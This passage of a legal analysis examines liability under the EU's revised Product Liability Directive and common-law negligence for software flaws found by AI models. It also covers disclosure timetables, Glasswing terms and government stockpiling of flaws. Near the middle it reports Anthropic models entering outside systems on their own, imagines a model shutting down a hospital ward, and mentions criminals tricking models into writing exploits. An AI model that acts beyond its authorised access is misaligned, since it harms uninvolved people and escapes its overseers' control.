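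A breach of the Act can still be useful evidence in a claim for damages. A vendor that ignored its legal duty to fix a known flaw would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. According to the Act's preamble, a vendor could also be strictly liable under the revised Product Liability Directive if a missing security update causes damage. If an authority's decision recorded when the vendor learned of the flaw and when it released the patch, the hospital's lawyers would not have to get those dates from the vendor, which might otherwise take years.

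## Who can claim, and from whom, under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive?

In the EU, a patient injured because hackers used a software flaw to shut down a hospital will soon be able to claim against the software's vendor without proving carelessness. The vendor will generally not be liable to the patient if the hackers only copy her records.

Both results follow from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm that defective products, including software, cause to people. An EU directive works through national laws, so the patient would sue under her own country's version.

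### When the new rules start

The new directive covers products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive's original wording accidentally left products launched on 9 December itself under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the error in May.

The starting date matters for flaws that AI models have already found because nearly all are in older software. If courts follow the Commission's view of the Cyber Resilience Act, that a software version reaches the market only once, a program released in November 2026 will stay under the 1985 rules even if people download it later. Those rules do not mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover it. A major update could bring an old program under the new rules if it amounts to a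 substantial modification, but an ordinary security patch would not.

By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 member states by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

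Germany has since passed its law. The Bundestag scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new rules apply there from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden is likely to be late, because the bill that a parliamentary committee backed on 19 November would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also apply the directive, although it is outside the EU (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

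A patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. Under settled EU case law, her national courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. She may also be able to sue her government for the delay, but getting compensation that way is much harder than by suing the vendor.

### Patients can claim, but hospitals cannot

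Only natural persons (human beings) have a right to compensation under the directive. The patient can claim without having a contract with the vendor or having used the software. The hospital is a legal person, so it has no claim of its own. Under Musser's proposal for the United States, by contrast, the hospital could sue but its patients generally could not.

Some organisations can still bring a patient's claim. An insurer that has paid for her treatment may take over her right to compensation. Health insurers may become the most important claimants, since they have lawyers and can combine many cases. Consumer organisations can bring group actions. Some countries also let relatives claim for their own losses when a patient dies.

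Claimants must sue within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. They also lose the right to claim ten years after the product reached the market, unless they have already sued. The ten-year limit is extended to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Which losses count

The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work, and data that the owner uses even partly for work. The table applies these rules to common results of an attack.

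| What happens | Can the victim claim from the vendor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attack shuts down a ward's systems and a patient suffers lasting injury | Yes | Personal injury |
| Hackers publish a patient's records | No | A privacy breach does not count by itself |
| The patient then develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder | Unclear | Medically recognised psychological harm counts, but here it results from a privacy breach |
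| Malware wipes the family photos on a home computer | Yes, unless she can restore them for free | Loss of private data |
| Malware wipes a translator's work files | No | Data used for work |
| Hackers make an internet-connected boiler burst and flood a flat | Yes for the flat, no for the boiler | The defective product itself does not count |
| Thieves use stolen details to empty a patient's bank account | Probably not | Purely financial loss |
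| A hospital pays a ransom and cancels operations | No | The hospital is not a natural person |

The new rules are more generous than the old ones for the losses they cover. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists compensation for property damage of any amount among the main changes, whereas the 1985 directive excluded the first €500. Member states can also no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability.

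It is less clear whether an individual can claim for a ransom. Suppose criminals encrypt someone's private photos and she pays €400 to get them back. She could argue that the ransom was a cost of recovering corrupted data, which the directive covers. A vendor would reply that the payment was extortion, and that the criminals may not even return the files. No court has decided this yet.

Leaked data is the most important exclusion, because leaks are a common result of attacks. The directive's preamble distinguishes leaks from the destruction of data and leaves leaks to data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, patients can claim compensation, including for distress, from an organisation that failed to protect their data, which is usually the hospital. A vendor that only supplied the software and never handled the records is not covered by that rule. The hospital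 may try to recover the money from the vendor, but its licence probably limits how much it can get.

Personal injury claims against vendors will therefore be rare and may be hard to prove. In September 2020 a ransomware attack closed the emergency department of Düsseldorf's university hospital, and a woman died after an ambulance took her to another city instead. Prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused her death.

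### When a flaw makes software defective

Software is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court considers what the public at large may expect, so the victim's personal hopes and the vendor's own standards are not decisive. People may expect more safety from a ventilator than from a game. The court must take all the circumstances into account, including how people will foreseeably use the product and how long it should last.

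A vulnerability can make a product defective, but the directive does not treat every vulnerability as a defect. The public can expect a booking program to reject a password printed in its manual, but can hardly expect it to keep out a foreign intelligence agency that spends a year attacking it. Most flaws that AI models find fall between these examples, and courts will have to decide case by case.

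A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". Once the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027, a vendor that releases a new program with a known exploitable flaw will breach such a requirement. The directive also covers some products that the Act does not, such as infusion pumps and programs that people use only through a browser, so patients may have a claim even where the Act does not apply.

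A vendor does not admit a defect by releasing a patch, because a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective. Without this rule, company lawyers might see every patch as evidence against the company. Warnings give a vendor little protection, since listing an unsafe product's dangers does not make it safe.

A vendor can also be liable for not supplying security updates. The maker of an ordinary product is not liable if the defect arose after the product left its control. A software vendor remains in control while it can supply updates, so it cannot use this defence when the product became unsafe for lack of a security update. Most vulnerabilities are in the code from the start, so the defence would not apply to them anyway. The rule matters more for a program that was safe enough when it came out but became unsafe as attackers improved.

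The directive does not require anyone to write updates, and it sets no date when a vendor may stop. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vendor may end support after five years if customers cannot reasonably expect to use the product for longer. A patient could still bring a claim in the eighth year. The vendor would argue that nobody was entitled to expect safety from a program so far past its announced lifespan. That argument is reasonable for a cheap phone app but weaker for equipment that hospitals commonly use for 15 years.

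### How a patient proves her case

The patient has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She will know almost nothing about the software, so the directive helps her in two ways.

If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. This could include test results, bug reports and the findings of an AI scan, with their dates. The vendor may have to compile documents that did not exist before, and the court can require it to present them in a form the claimant can understand. Reed Smith says this is a large change for countries where parties traditionally disclose little, and warns that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. A vendor could therefore have to disclose an in-house lawyer's email advising engineers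 to stop looking for flaws.

The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document. It will need that power for a list of unpatched flaws. The vendor can ask the patient for evidence too, but the directive has no rule for getting evidence from anyone outside the case. If the proof that somebody knew about the flaw is in the files of a bank or an AI developer that the patient has not sued, she must rely on national procedure to get it.

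The other kind of help is a set of presumptions, which shift the burden of proof to the vendor on particular points.

- The court presumes a defect if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once there is a proven defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind typically results from it.
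- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

If a flaw in the booking program let anyone take it over remotely, and the hospital's systems failed the same night, the patient could ask the court to presume that the attackers used that flaw. The vendor could rebut the presumption with logs showing that the attackers got in with a nurse's stolen password. Evidence that attackers got in another way could easily decide a case, since those in the Check Point campaign used a different flaw from the one found with Mythos. The patient would still need medical evidence that the delay had made her worse.

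Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed easier tests than "excessive difficulties". The directive does not expressly allow easier tests, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether the two countries can keep them.

### The hacker's share stays with the vendor

The vendor's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a vulnerability, so the vendor cannot avoid liability by blaming the hackers, as many American vendors have. The vendor must compensate the patient in full and can then try to recover the money from the hackers, though this usually fails.

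The same rule may apply when the hospital is at fault. Suppose the vendor released a patch in March, the hospital ignored it, and the attack came in June. The patient would argue that, because she is not responsible for the hospital's omission, it counts as the omission of a third party and the vendor still owes her full compensation.

The vendor would point to the preamble, which says that liability for missing updates should not apply when the product's owner fails to install one. But the patient seems to have the better argument on the wording, because her complaint concerns a flaw present when the program was released, and the vendor did supply the update. A court might still find that the program was not defective because, with a prompt patch, it gave all the safety that anyone could expect. If the vendor has to pay, national law decides whether it can recover part of the money from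 the hospital.

A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if the patient herself was careless, for example by ignoring updates on her own computer that would have prevented the damage.

### What if nobody could have found the flaw?

Under the development risk defence, a vendor is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the vendor knew or could afford.

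The 1985 directive had a similar defence, and older cases show how narrow it is. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that knowledge counts against a manufacturer only if it was accessible when the product came out. The court's adviser gave the example of research published only in a local Chinese-language journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably have known about. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to let a bottler use the defence after a mineral water bottle exploded, because the risk of hairline cracks in glass was already known. It didn't matter that the bottler could not have detected the crack in that particular bottle.

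A software vendor could face the same reasoning, since programmers have known about the common types of flaw for decades. The vendor could reply that a vulnerability is part of the design and present in every copy, unlike an accidental crack in one bottle. The German court's reasoning left room for the defence in design cases, but even then the vendor has to show that the flaw itself could not have been discovered.

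AI makes it much harder for a vendor to show that nobody could have found its flaw. Anthropic's model found a flaw in OpenBSD that experts had missed for decades. A vendor might once have used such a history as evidence, but now a claimant's expert can point to a model that finds flaws of the same kind and ask why it would have missed the vendor's.

It is debatable whether a restricted model's abilities count as accessible knowledge. A vendor that could not get Mythos Preview in April 2026 could reasonably argue that its abilities did not count, but that argument has had little force since Anthropic widened access. The argument could regain force if a developer keeps a much stronger model to itself, because a flaw that only such a model could find would resemble the discovery in the Manchurian journal.

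The directive is also unclear about timing. The relevant article refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. A vendor could read this as a choice and rely on the earlier date. One passage in the preamble repeats that wording, but another mentions only the period of control, which lasts as long as the vendor can supply updates. If that whole period counts, a flaw that no tool could find in 2027 stops being excusable once a model can find it in 2029. This reading fits the rest of the directive better, since the vendor is also liable for missing updates throughout that period.

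The vendor must also prove that the flaw could not have been discovered at the time. Even if its expert ran the best model of the time on the old code ten times and found nothing, an eleventh run might have found the flaw, because a model may miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next. The attack also weakens the vendor's case, because somebody evidently did discover the flaw.

The defence does not take cost into account. If an audit would have revealed the flaw, the vendor cannot excuse itself by showing that the audit would have cost more than the harm it would have prevented. The Hand formula would allow that excuse.

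The defence still has some use against entirely new kinds of attack. Spectre, an attack published in 2018, steals data by exploiting a technique that makes processors faster. It affected chips designed many years earlier, and a chip maker could plausibly have argued that nobody understood the danger when they were designed. Such cases are rare. Vendors will more often do better to argue that the product was not defective, because the public cannot expect perfect code. AI may weaken that argument too, as people come to expect vendors to use it to find flaws.

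According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether. Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, and Hungary limits it for medicines.

Vendors have a few other defences, but complying with the law is one only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A vendor that followed every security standard could still be liable, whereas the safe harbours that American reformers have proposed would protect it.

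### Several firms, one loss

If a defective component made the product unsafe, the patient can claim from the company that made the component as well as from the product's vendor. They are jointly and severally liable, so she can collect full compensation from either.

If the booking program's flaw is in a library that the vendor bought from another firm, and a court awards the patient €90,000, she collects it from the vendor. If national law puts two-thirds of the responsibility on the library's maker, the vendor can recover €60,000 from that firm. The directive lets the vendor give up this right by contract when the component's maker is a small software firm. In that case the vendor bears the whole €90,000, and the patient can still collect the full award.

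Under the directive, no contract can limit what the patient receives, even through the kind of licence clause that American courts routinely enforce. The directive doesn't cover the hospital's own losses, so a licence can still limit liability for those.

Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's library into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the library's flaws. The exemption does not apply if the developer charges for the software, or takes users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other programs. If an attacker used the Rejetto flaw to reach a patient's home computer through a free copy of the program, nobody would be liable under the directive.

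### Who counts as an economic operator

The directive imposes liability only on "economic operators", which means the manufacturer of a product or component, the provider of a digital service that the product needs, and certain firms in the supply chain.

| Party | Is it liable for the flawed software? |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes |
| Maker of a commercial component | Yes, if the component made the product defective |
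| EU importer or authorised representative of a foreign vendor | Yes, alongside the vendor |
| Distributor | Only if no liable firm in the EU is identifiable and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Volunteer maintainer | No |
| Hospital that runs the software | No, unless it also made or substantially modified it |
| Access holder that only examined the software | No |
| Developer of the AI model that found the flaw | No |

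The rules on importers are meant to save people from suing abroad. They work less well for software that customers download directly from an American vendor, because there may be no importer. An app store is liable only if it leads customers to believe that it, or a trader it controls, supplies the app, and then fails to name a liable firm.

An access holder that scans somebody else's program is not liable under the directive for flaws in that program, because it does not make, import or distribute it. This is true even if it finds a serious flaw and tells nobody, since the directive has no rule about failing to report flaws. Repairing its own copy would rarely make it a manufacturer, because a security fix is seldom a substantial modification. It is liable for flaws in products that it sells itself.

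The model's developer is in the same position with respect to the software its model examines. It could become liable if another firm built the model into a product. For example, a firewall might send suspicious traffic to an AI model and block whatever the model flags. The model would then be a component, or a service that the firewall needs, and its developer could be liable if the model's failure made the firewall defective. A single scan of a program's code is different because the program runs without it.

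The directive leaves other national rules on liability in place, so a patient can still try to prove that an access holder or a developer was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make such claims easier in cases involving AI. In October, lawmakers were split over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

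### Could the model itself be the defective product?

An AI model is software, and the revised directive's preamble names AI developers as manufacturers. The directive also covers restricted models that run on remote servers, because the method of supply makes no difference. Models that European customers were already using in early December 2026 will probably stay under the 1985 directive, so the revised one will matter mainly for their successors.

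A model that finds a real flaw has done what its users wanted, so it is hard to call the model defective for finding it. The report it produces is not a product, because the directive excludes information. In 2021 the Court of Justice drew the same distinction in the case of a reader who injured her foot by following a newspaper's advice to treat pain with grated horseradish. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A list of flaws stolen from an access holder is also information, so it is not a product either.

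A claim would be stronger if the model's safeguards had failed. If a criminal tricked a generally available model into writing an exploit and used it to shut down a hospital, a patient injured as a result could argue that the public is entitled to expect safeguards that resist simple tricks. The rule about third parties would then stop the developer from blaming the criminal.

The developer would answer that a kitchen knife is not defective just because a murderer can use it. It could also cite a passage in the preamble that describes foreseeable use as use that may result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", though a court need not apply that passage here because it concerns a different rule, on obvious malfunctions. The patient would also have to prove that the criminal could not have got the exploit elsewhere, or persuade the court to presume it. The claim is weaker still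 if the criminal was a vetted user, because the developer relaxes the safeguards for vetted users on purpose. The failure in that case is the decision to admit the user, which is a matter of the developer's care and has little to do with the product's safety.

The case for calling the model defective is strongest when the model does the damage itself. Anthropic's models had entered outside systems on their own in four cases by September. If a model scanning a bank's network entered a hospital's systems by itself and shut down a ward, an injured patient could rely on another passage in the preamble, which says that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. She would not have to explain how the model works to show that proof was too difficult. The developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger,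 because it had published reports of the earlier incidents itself.

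## What does an organisation with access to the model owe to others?

A bank that searches other people's software with a restricted model can harm strangers by keeping quiet about a flaw, by publishing it too early or in too much detail, or by letting thieves get hold of the model or its findings. The EU's product liability rules cover none of these acts, because the bank did not supply the software. An injured person would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which in the United States and England is least likely to hold the bank liable for keeping quiet.

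### Keeping quiet about a flaw

Under the common law, the judge-made law that both countries share, nobody has a general duty to rescue a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Bigan urged Yania to jump into a deep trench of water and then did nothing as Yania drowned. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected the claim brought by Yania's widow because Bigan had no legal duty to help.

A bank that fixes a vulnerability in its own copy of a software library and tells nobody normally owes nothing to a hospital that uses the same library. Judges defend this rule by arguing that the law should not force people to be heroes, and that it is hard to single out one bystander from a crowd. Neither reason fits the bank well, since reporting the flaw would take only some staff time and the bank may be the only one that knows about it.

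Courts recognise several exceptions.

| Exception | Ordinary example | Could it apply to an access holder? |
|---|---|---|
| A special relationship with the victim | An innkeeper must help a guest who falls ill | Only towards its own customers and staff |
| A special relationship with the wrongdoer | A therapist must act if a patient threatens to kill somebody (*Tarasoff*, 1976) | Rarely, since it does not know the attacker |
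| Creating the danger | A driver who knocks somebody down must help | Yes, if the flaw leaked from its own files |
| Beginning to help | A passer-by who takes charge of an injured man must not leave him worse off | Possibly, if a maintainer relied on a promised report |
| Stopping somebody else from helping | A bartender would not let a man use the telephone to call the police (*Soldano*, 1983) | Possibly, for whoever imposed a ban on warnings |

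The rule about people who begin to help matters most for a developer that itself scans open-source code. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes a free service, OSS Scanner, that regularly checks the code of enrolled projects and sends the findings to their maintainers. A maintainer who enrols may stop running other checks. If Anthropic then found a serious flaw and failed to pass it on, the project's users could be worse off than if the service had never existed. However, American courts usually limit this rule to physical harm, so it would not usually help patients whose records were stolen.

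Outside that service, Anthropic is in much the same position as the bank. It has no duty to search a volunteer's code, and probably none to report what it finds. Its public promise to report makes little difference, because the hospital's patients have never heard of it and so cannot have relied on it.

France and Germany make it a crime not to help a person in danger when helping is safe. Those laws are meant for emergencies such as road accidents, and a software flaw that no attacker has yet found would rarely count as one. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to tell maintainers about flaws will not apply to a bank that only runs the software.

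An organisation may also stay silent for commercial advantage. In *The Claude Mythos Problem*, Flores and Kuebelbeck imagine a Glasswing partner that scans a competitor's software, finds serious flaws and withholds them as competitive intelligence. They work for ZeroFox, which sells threat monitoring, and they give no example of this happening. Anthropic changed the programme's rules after they wrote, and since October has limited ordinary use to an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus bug bounties and coordinated disclosure. Scanning a rival's product and withholding the flaws fits none of these uses, so Anthropic could expel the company, but the rival would still have no obvious claim for the silence itself.

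### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

For the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's contracts required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, so they could not warn outsiders. According to Quartz, partners had asked for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them once their involvement was known.

Anthropic loosened the terms in May 2026. Partners can now share findings, tools and code with security teams at other companies, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Partners must still follow the norms of coordinated disclosure.

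Anthropic changed the terms during an argument about whether the old ones left smaller organisations exposed. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". He urged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach. Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before, so his letter cannot have been the only cause.

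The new terms allow partners to warn others but do not require it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the terms also do not address the critics' main complaint, that partners still learn about flaws before everyone else. The published rules impose no duty to report, but the additional programme terms that Anthropic shows applicants before they join could.

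Since May, a partner that stays silent can no longer blame its contract. If the old terms did stop a partner from warning a maintainer, Anthropic's position in the weeks before the change was close to the bartender's. A claim against Anthropic would need a physical injury caused by a flaw that a partner had wanted to report at the time, and nobody has described such a case.

### Searching without breaking the law

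A finder who reports a flaw must have found it legally. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets the computer's owner sue. Studying open-source code on one's own machine does not break this law, but probing a hospital's live server without permission probably does, even if the researcher only wants to help. AI models make accidental unauthorised access more likely, because a model that has found a flaw in a program may go on to test it against a real system.

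In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. That policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so a state prosecutor can still bring a case under state law, and a vendor can still sue. Copyright law adds another risk, because it forbids breaking the digital locks on software. An exemption covers good-faith security research, but it lasts only three years at a time.

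Some countries give researchers a legal reason to report flaws. Portugal, for example, changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect researchers who meet certain conditions, including reporting the flaw promptly. In the United States, a report can instead incriminate the researcher, because the vendor learns from it who has been looking and how.

### From 90 days to 30

Coordinated disclosure is the nearest thing security researchers have to a professional standard. Its best-known time limit comes from Project Zero, a team at Google that hunts for flaws in widely used software. Until November 2026, the team gave vendors 90 days to release a patch, and then users another 30 days to install it, before publishing the details. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the details come out on day 77.

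Google and Anthropic have both abandoned this timetable. On 13 November Google's Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and announced that it would shorten its main limit in stages. On 16 November Anthropic announced shorter limits for reports sent from the start of 2027. The table shows how many days each organisation waits before publishing.

| Situation | Anthropic, reports sent before 1 January 2027 | Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero |
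|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw, no patch | 90 | 30 | 90 now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Any other flaw, no patch | 90 | 45 | The same |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 | 30 | None |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Extension when a fix is close | 14 | 14 | None |

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027. If no patch has appeared by 3 February, it aims to publish. If the maintainer releases a patch on 14 January, Anthropic may announce the flaw then but would normally hold back the full technical details until 13 February. If the maintainer has not replied by 19 January, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator, an organisation that helps finders reach vendors.

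Both organisations give rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so nobody can expect it to stay private for 90 days. They disagree about what happens after a patch. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy. The Rejetto flaw is slight evidence against this, since VulnCheck saw no attack until after the detailed write-up, more than two months after the patch. But Rejetto's HFS is an obscure program, and attackers would probably study a Windows patch much sooner.

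Project Zero also consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They feared that a sudden change would expose flaws before anyone could fix them. They also said that strict deadlines would push engineers to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, and that vendors that could not meet a deadline might stop trying. Google responded by shortening the limit gradually. Anthropic is making the whole change in one step, although it will agree a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure or internet standards.

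Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic labels the finding as an AI discovery and includes a suggested patch where it can. It also tries to agree a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending a large batch. Pacing eases the load on volunteers, but it delays reports of flaws that Anthropic has already confirmed.

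The new disclosure deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to these findings, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). This could be a large gap, because most of Anthropic's reports have gone out without outside review, though its own staff may have checked some of them.

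Anthropic has not always kept to its existing limit either. It acknowledged in November that some critical and high-severity reports were more than 90 days old and still secret, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. It also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as moderate gets 15 more days.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is looser and sets no fixed time limits. A security engineer reviews every report, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently. The lack of time limits suits flaws that are difficult to repair, but a patient's lawyer could not point to a date by which OpenAI should have made the flaw public.

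### Publishing too early or in too much detail

American law does little to stop a finder who ignores all of this and publishes at once. In 2008 three MIT students planned a conference talk on flaws in the Boston subway's fare cards. The transit authority sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the talk. Ten days later another judge lifted the order, finding that the computer fraud statute probably did not cover speaking to an audience. China, by contrast, generally forbids publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix.

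A negligence claim by a victim against a finder that published a vulnerability would be new. Publishing is an act, so the rule that nobody has to rescue strangers doesn't protect the finder. But the victim would have to show that the attacker relied on the publication and that the attacker's crime did not break the chain of causation and, in America, answer a free speech defence. Courts have allowed claims over published information in extreme cases. In 1997 a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, which a researcher who publishes to warn users does not.

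How much detail a finder discloses matters more here than when it discloses, because operators can switch off a feature without seeing a working exploit. A court that wanted to create a new duty would find it easiest to impose one on a finder that released a working exploit on the first day for an unpatched flaw in hospital software.

### Should following the custom protect a finder?

A bank's lawyer might advise it to say nothing about the flaw. Silence carries almost no legal risk, while reporting the flaw invites questions about how the bank found it, and publishing it carries a small risk of a lawsuit. The bank therefore has a legal incentive to stay silent, which is the worst choice for the hospital.

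A safe harbour for finders who follow coordinated disclosure would remove that incentive. The United States already has a partial one. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about threats, including vulnerabilities, with each other and the government. Congress wrote it for private exchanges, so it probably does not cover publication. It also explicitly creates no duty to share. The law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then revived it only for short periods, which makes it a poor basis for a company's long-term policy.

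A full safe harbour is difficult because someone must decide which custom counts. A bank that reports a serious flaw in January 2027 and publishes it 30 days later will be following Anthropic's timetable, but allowing only a third of the time Project Zero would allow for a flaw reported that month. Finders also write these rules themselves and can change them at will. A legislature would have to choose a timetable or appoint a body to set one, and allow for software that nobody can repair in a month.

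Without such a law, a court would probably treat coordinated disclosure as evidence of reasonable care but allow exceptions, much as Judge Hand treated the customs of tug owners. That approach seems about right for harm caused by publishing a flaw. A finder that kept to a recognised timetable should normally win, unless it knew something that made the timetable dangerous, such as a vendor's warning that a hospital's ventilators could not be updated in time. Keeping to the timetable should not protect against liability for leaks, since a finder can report a flaw on time and still store it carelessly.

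### Losing the model or its findings

The law is strictest with owners who fail to guard something dangerous that a thief then takes, though courts have disagreed even in these cases. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a Washington alley with the key in the ignition. A thief drove it away and ran someone over, and the court held the truck's owner liable. California's Supreme Court rejected a claim over a stolen car in 1954, but ten years later it allowed one over a heavy truck left overnight in a rough neighbourhood, unlocked and with its keys inside.

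A list of unpatched flaws with working exploits can do great damage in the wrong hands, and it is exactly what some thieves want. An organisation with access to the model that left such a list on an unprotected server would have a weak argument that the theft was unforeseeable. In America, the economic loss rule would still stop many claims over stolen money or records.

Anthropic's access rules would help show what reasonable care means. Applicants for Defense Access must confirm that staff need a second proof of identity besides a password, and that they replace the keys their programs use to reach the model at least once every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the second proof must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. An access holder makes these promises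 to Anthropic, so a patient cannot enforce them, but her lawyer could ask why the company broke a rule it had said it followed. Most of the rules protect the account, so nearly all of them could fail to cover a spreadsheet of findings sent to a contractor.

Causation would be harder to prove. The patient must show that the attackers used the stolen list rather than finding the flaw themselves, and this becomes more difficult as more models can find the same flaw. But a finder that told nobody about a flaw is harder to excuse when criminals are more likely to find it too.

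### What the contracts say about who pays

Published terms between developer and access holder leave most of the risk with the access holder. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic must indemnify its customers, meaning cover their legal defence and any award, only against claims that the service infringed somebody's intellectual property. A customer must indemnify Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to material the customer submitted, or to use that broke Anthropic's rules. The submitted material could arguably include any code the customer asked the model to scan. The customer's indemnity has no cap, but it excludes claims arising from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law.

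The terms limit other claims between the two to a year's fees. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $300,000 in a year, and patients win $5 million from the bank after thieves use one of its findings. The bank believes the thieves got the finding from Anthropic's stored copies. It could recover at most $300,000 from Anthropic, and it might get nothing, because the terms also exclude indirect losses. For services in preview, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000 or the fees paid, whichever is less. Glasswing partners may have negotiated something better, since their agreements are private.

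The contracts don't bind the patients, who signed nothing and can sue either company for its own negligence. They decide only who bears the loss afterwards. Disputes between the companies go to private arbitration, so the public may never learn the result.

Anthropic's terms treat a customer's prompts and the model's answers as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may share only with its own staff, agents and advisers unless the law requires more. If a reviewer at Anthropic noticed that a bank knew of a serious flaw in hospital software and had not reported it, these terms would appear to stop Anthropic from warning the vendor. Anthropic could ask the bank to report the flaw, or suspend the bank's access if the bank had broken the rules. The additional terms for restricted models should give Anthropic more freedom to warn vendors, and might already do so.

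### When a government keeps the flaw

Intelligence agencies kept quiet about software flaws long before AI could find them. America's National Security Agency (NSA) used a flaw in the Windows file-sharing system to break into foreign computers with an exploit called EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported that the NSA did this for more than five years. When the agency learned that the exploit had been stolen, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

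Criminals and spies soon used EternalBlue against computers that lacked the patch. On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which the US government blames on North Korea, spread around the world and made the English health service cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The NotPetya attack, which also used it, followed in June.

No victim recovered damages from the NSA. The US government can be sued for negligence only where Congress has allowed it, in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act excludes injuries suffered abroad, so English patients could not use it. It also excludes policy decisions, and keeping a flaw for spying is plainly one. Even where no exclusion applies, the government is liable only if a private person would be, so the NSA, like anyone else, generally has no duty to rescue strangers. A victim's best argument would have been that the agency stored the exploit carelessly,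 but the evidence would have been secret. The American drug maker Merck, which put its NotPetya losses at $1.4 billion, claimed on its insurance instead and settled in 2024.

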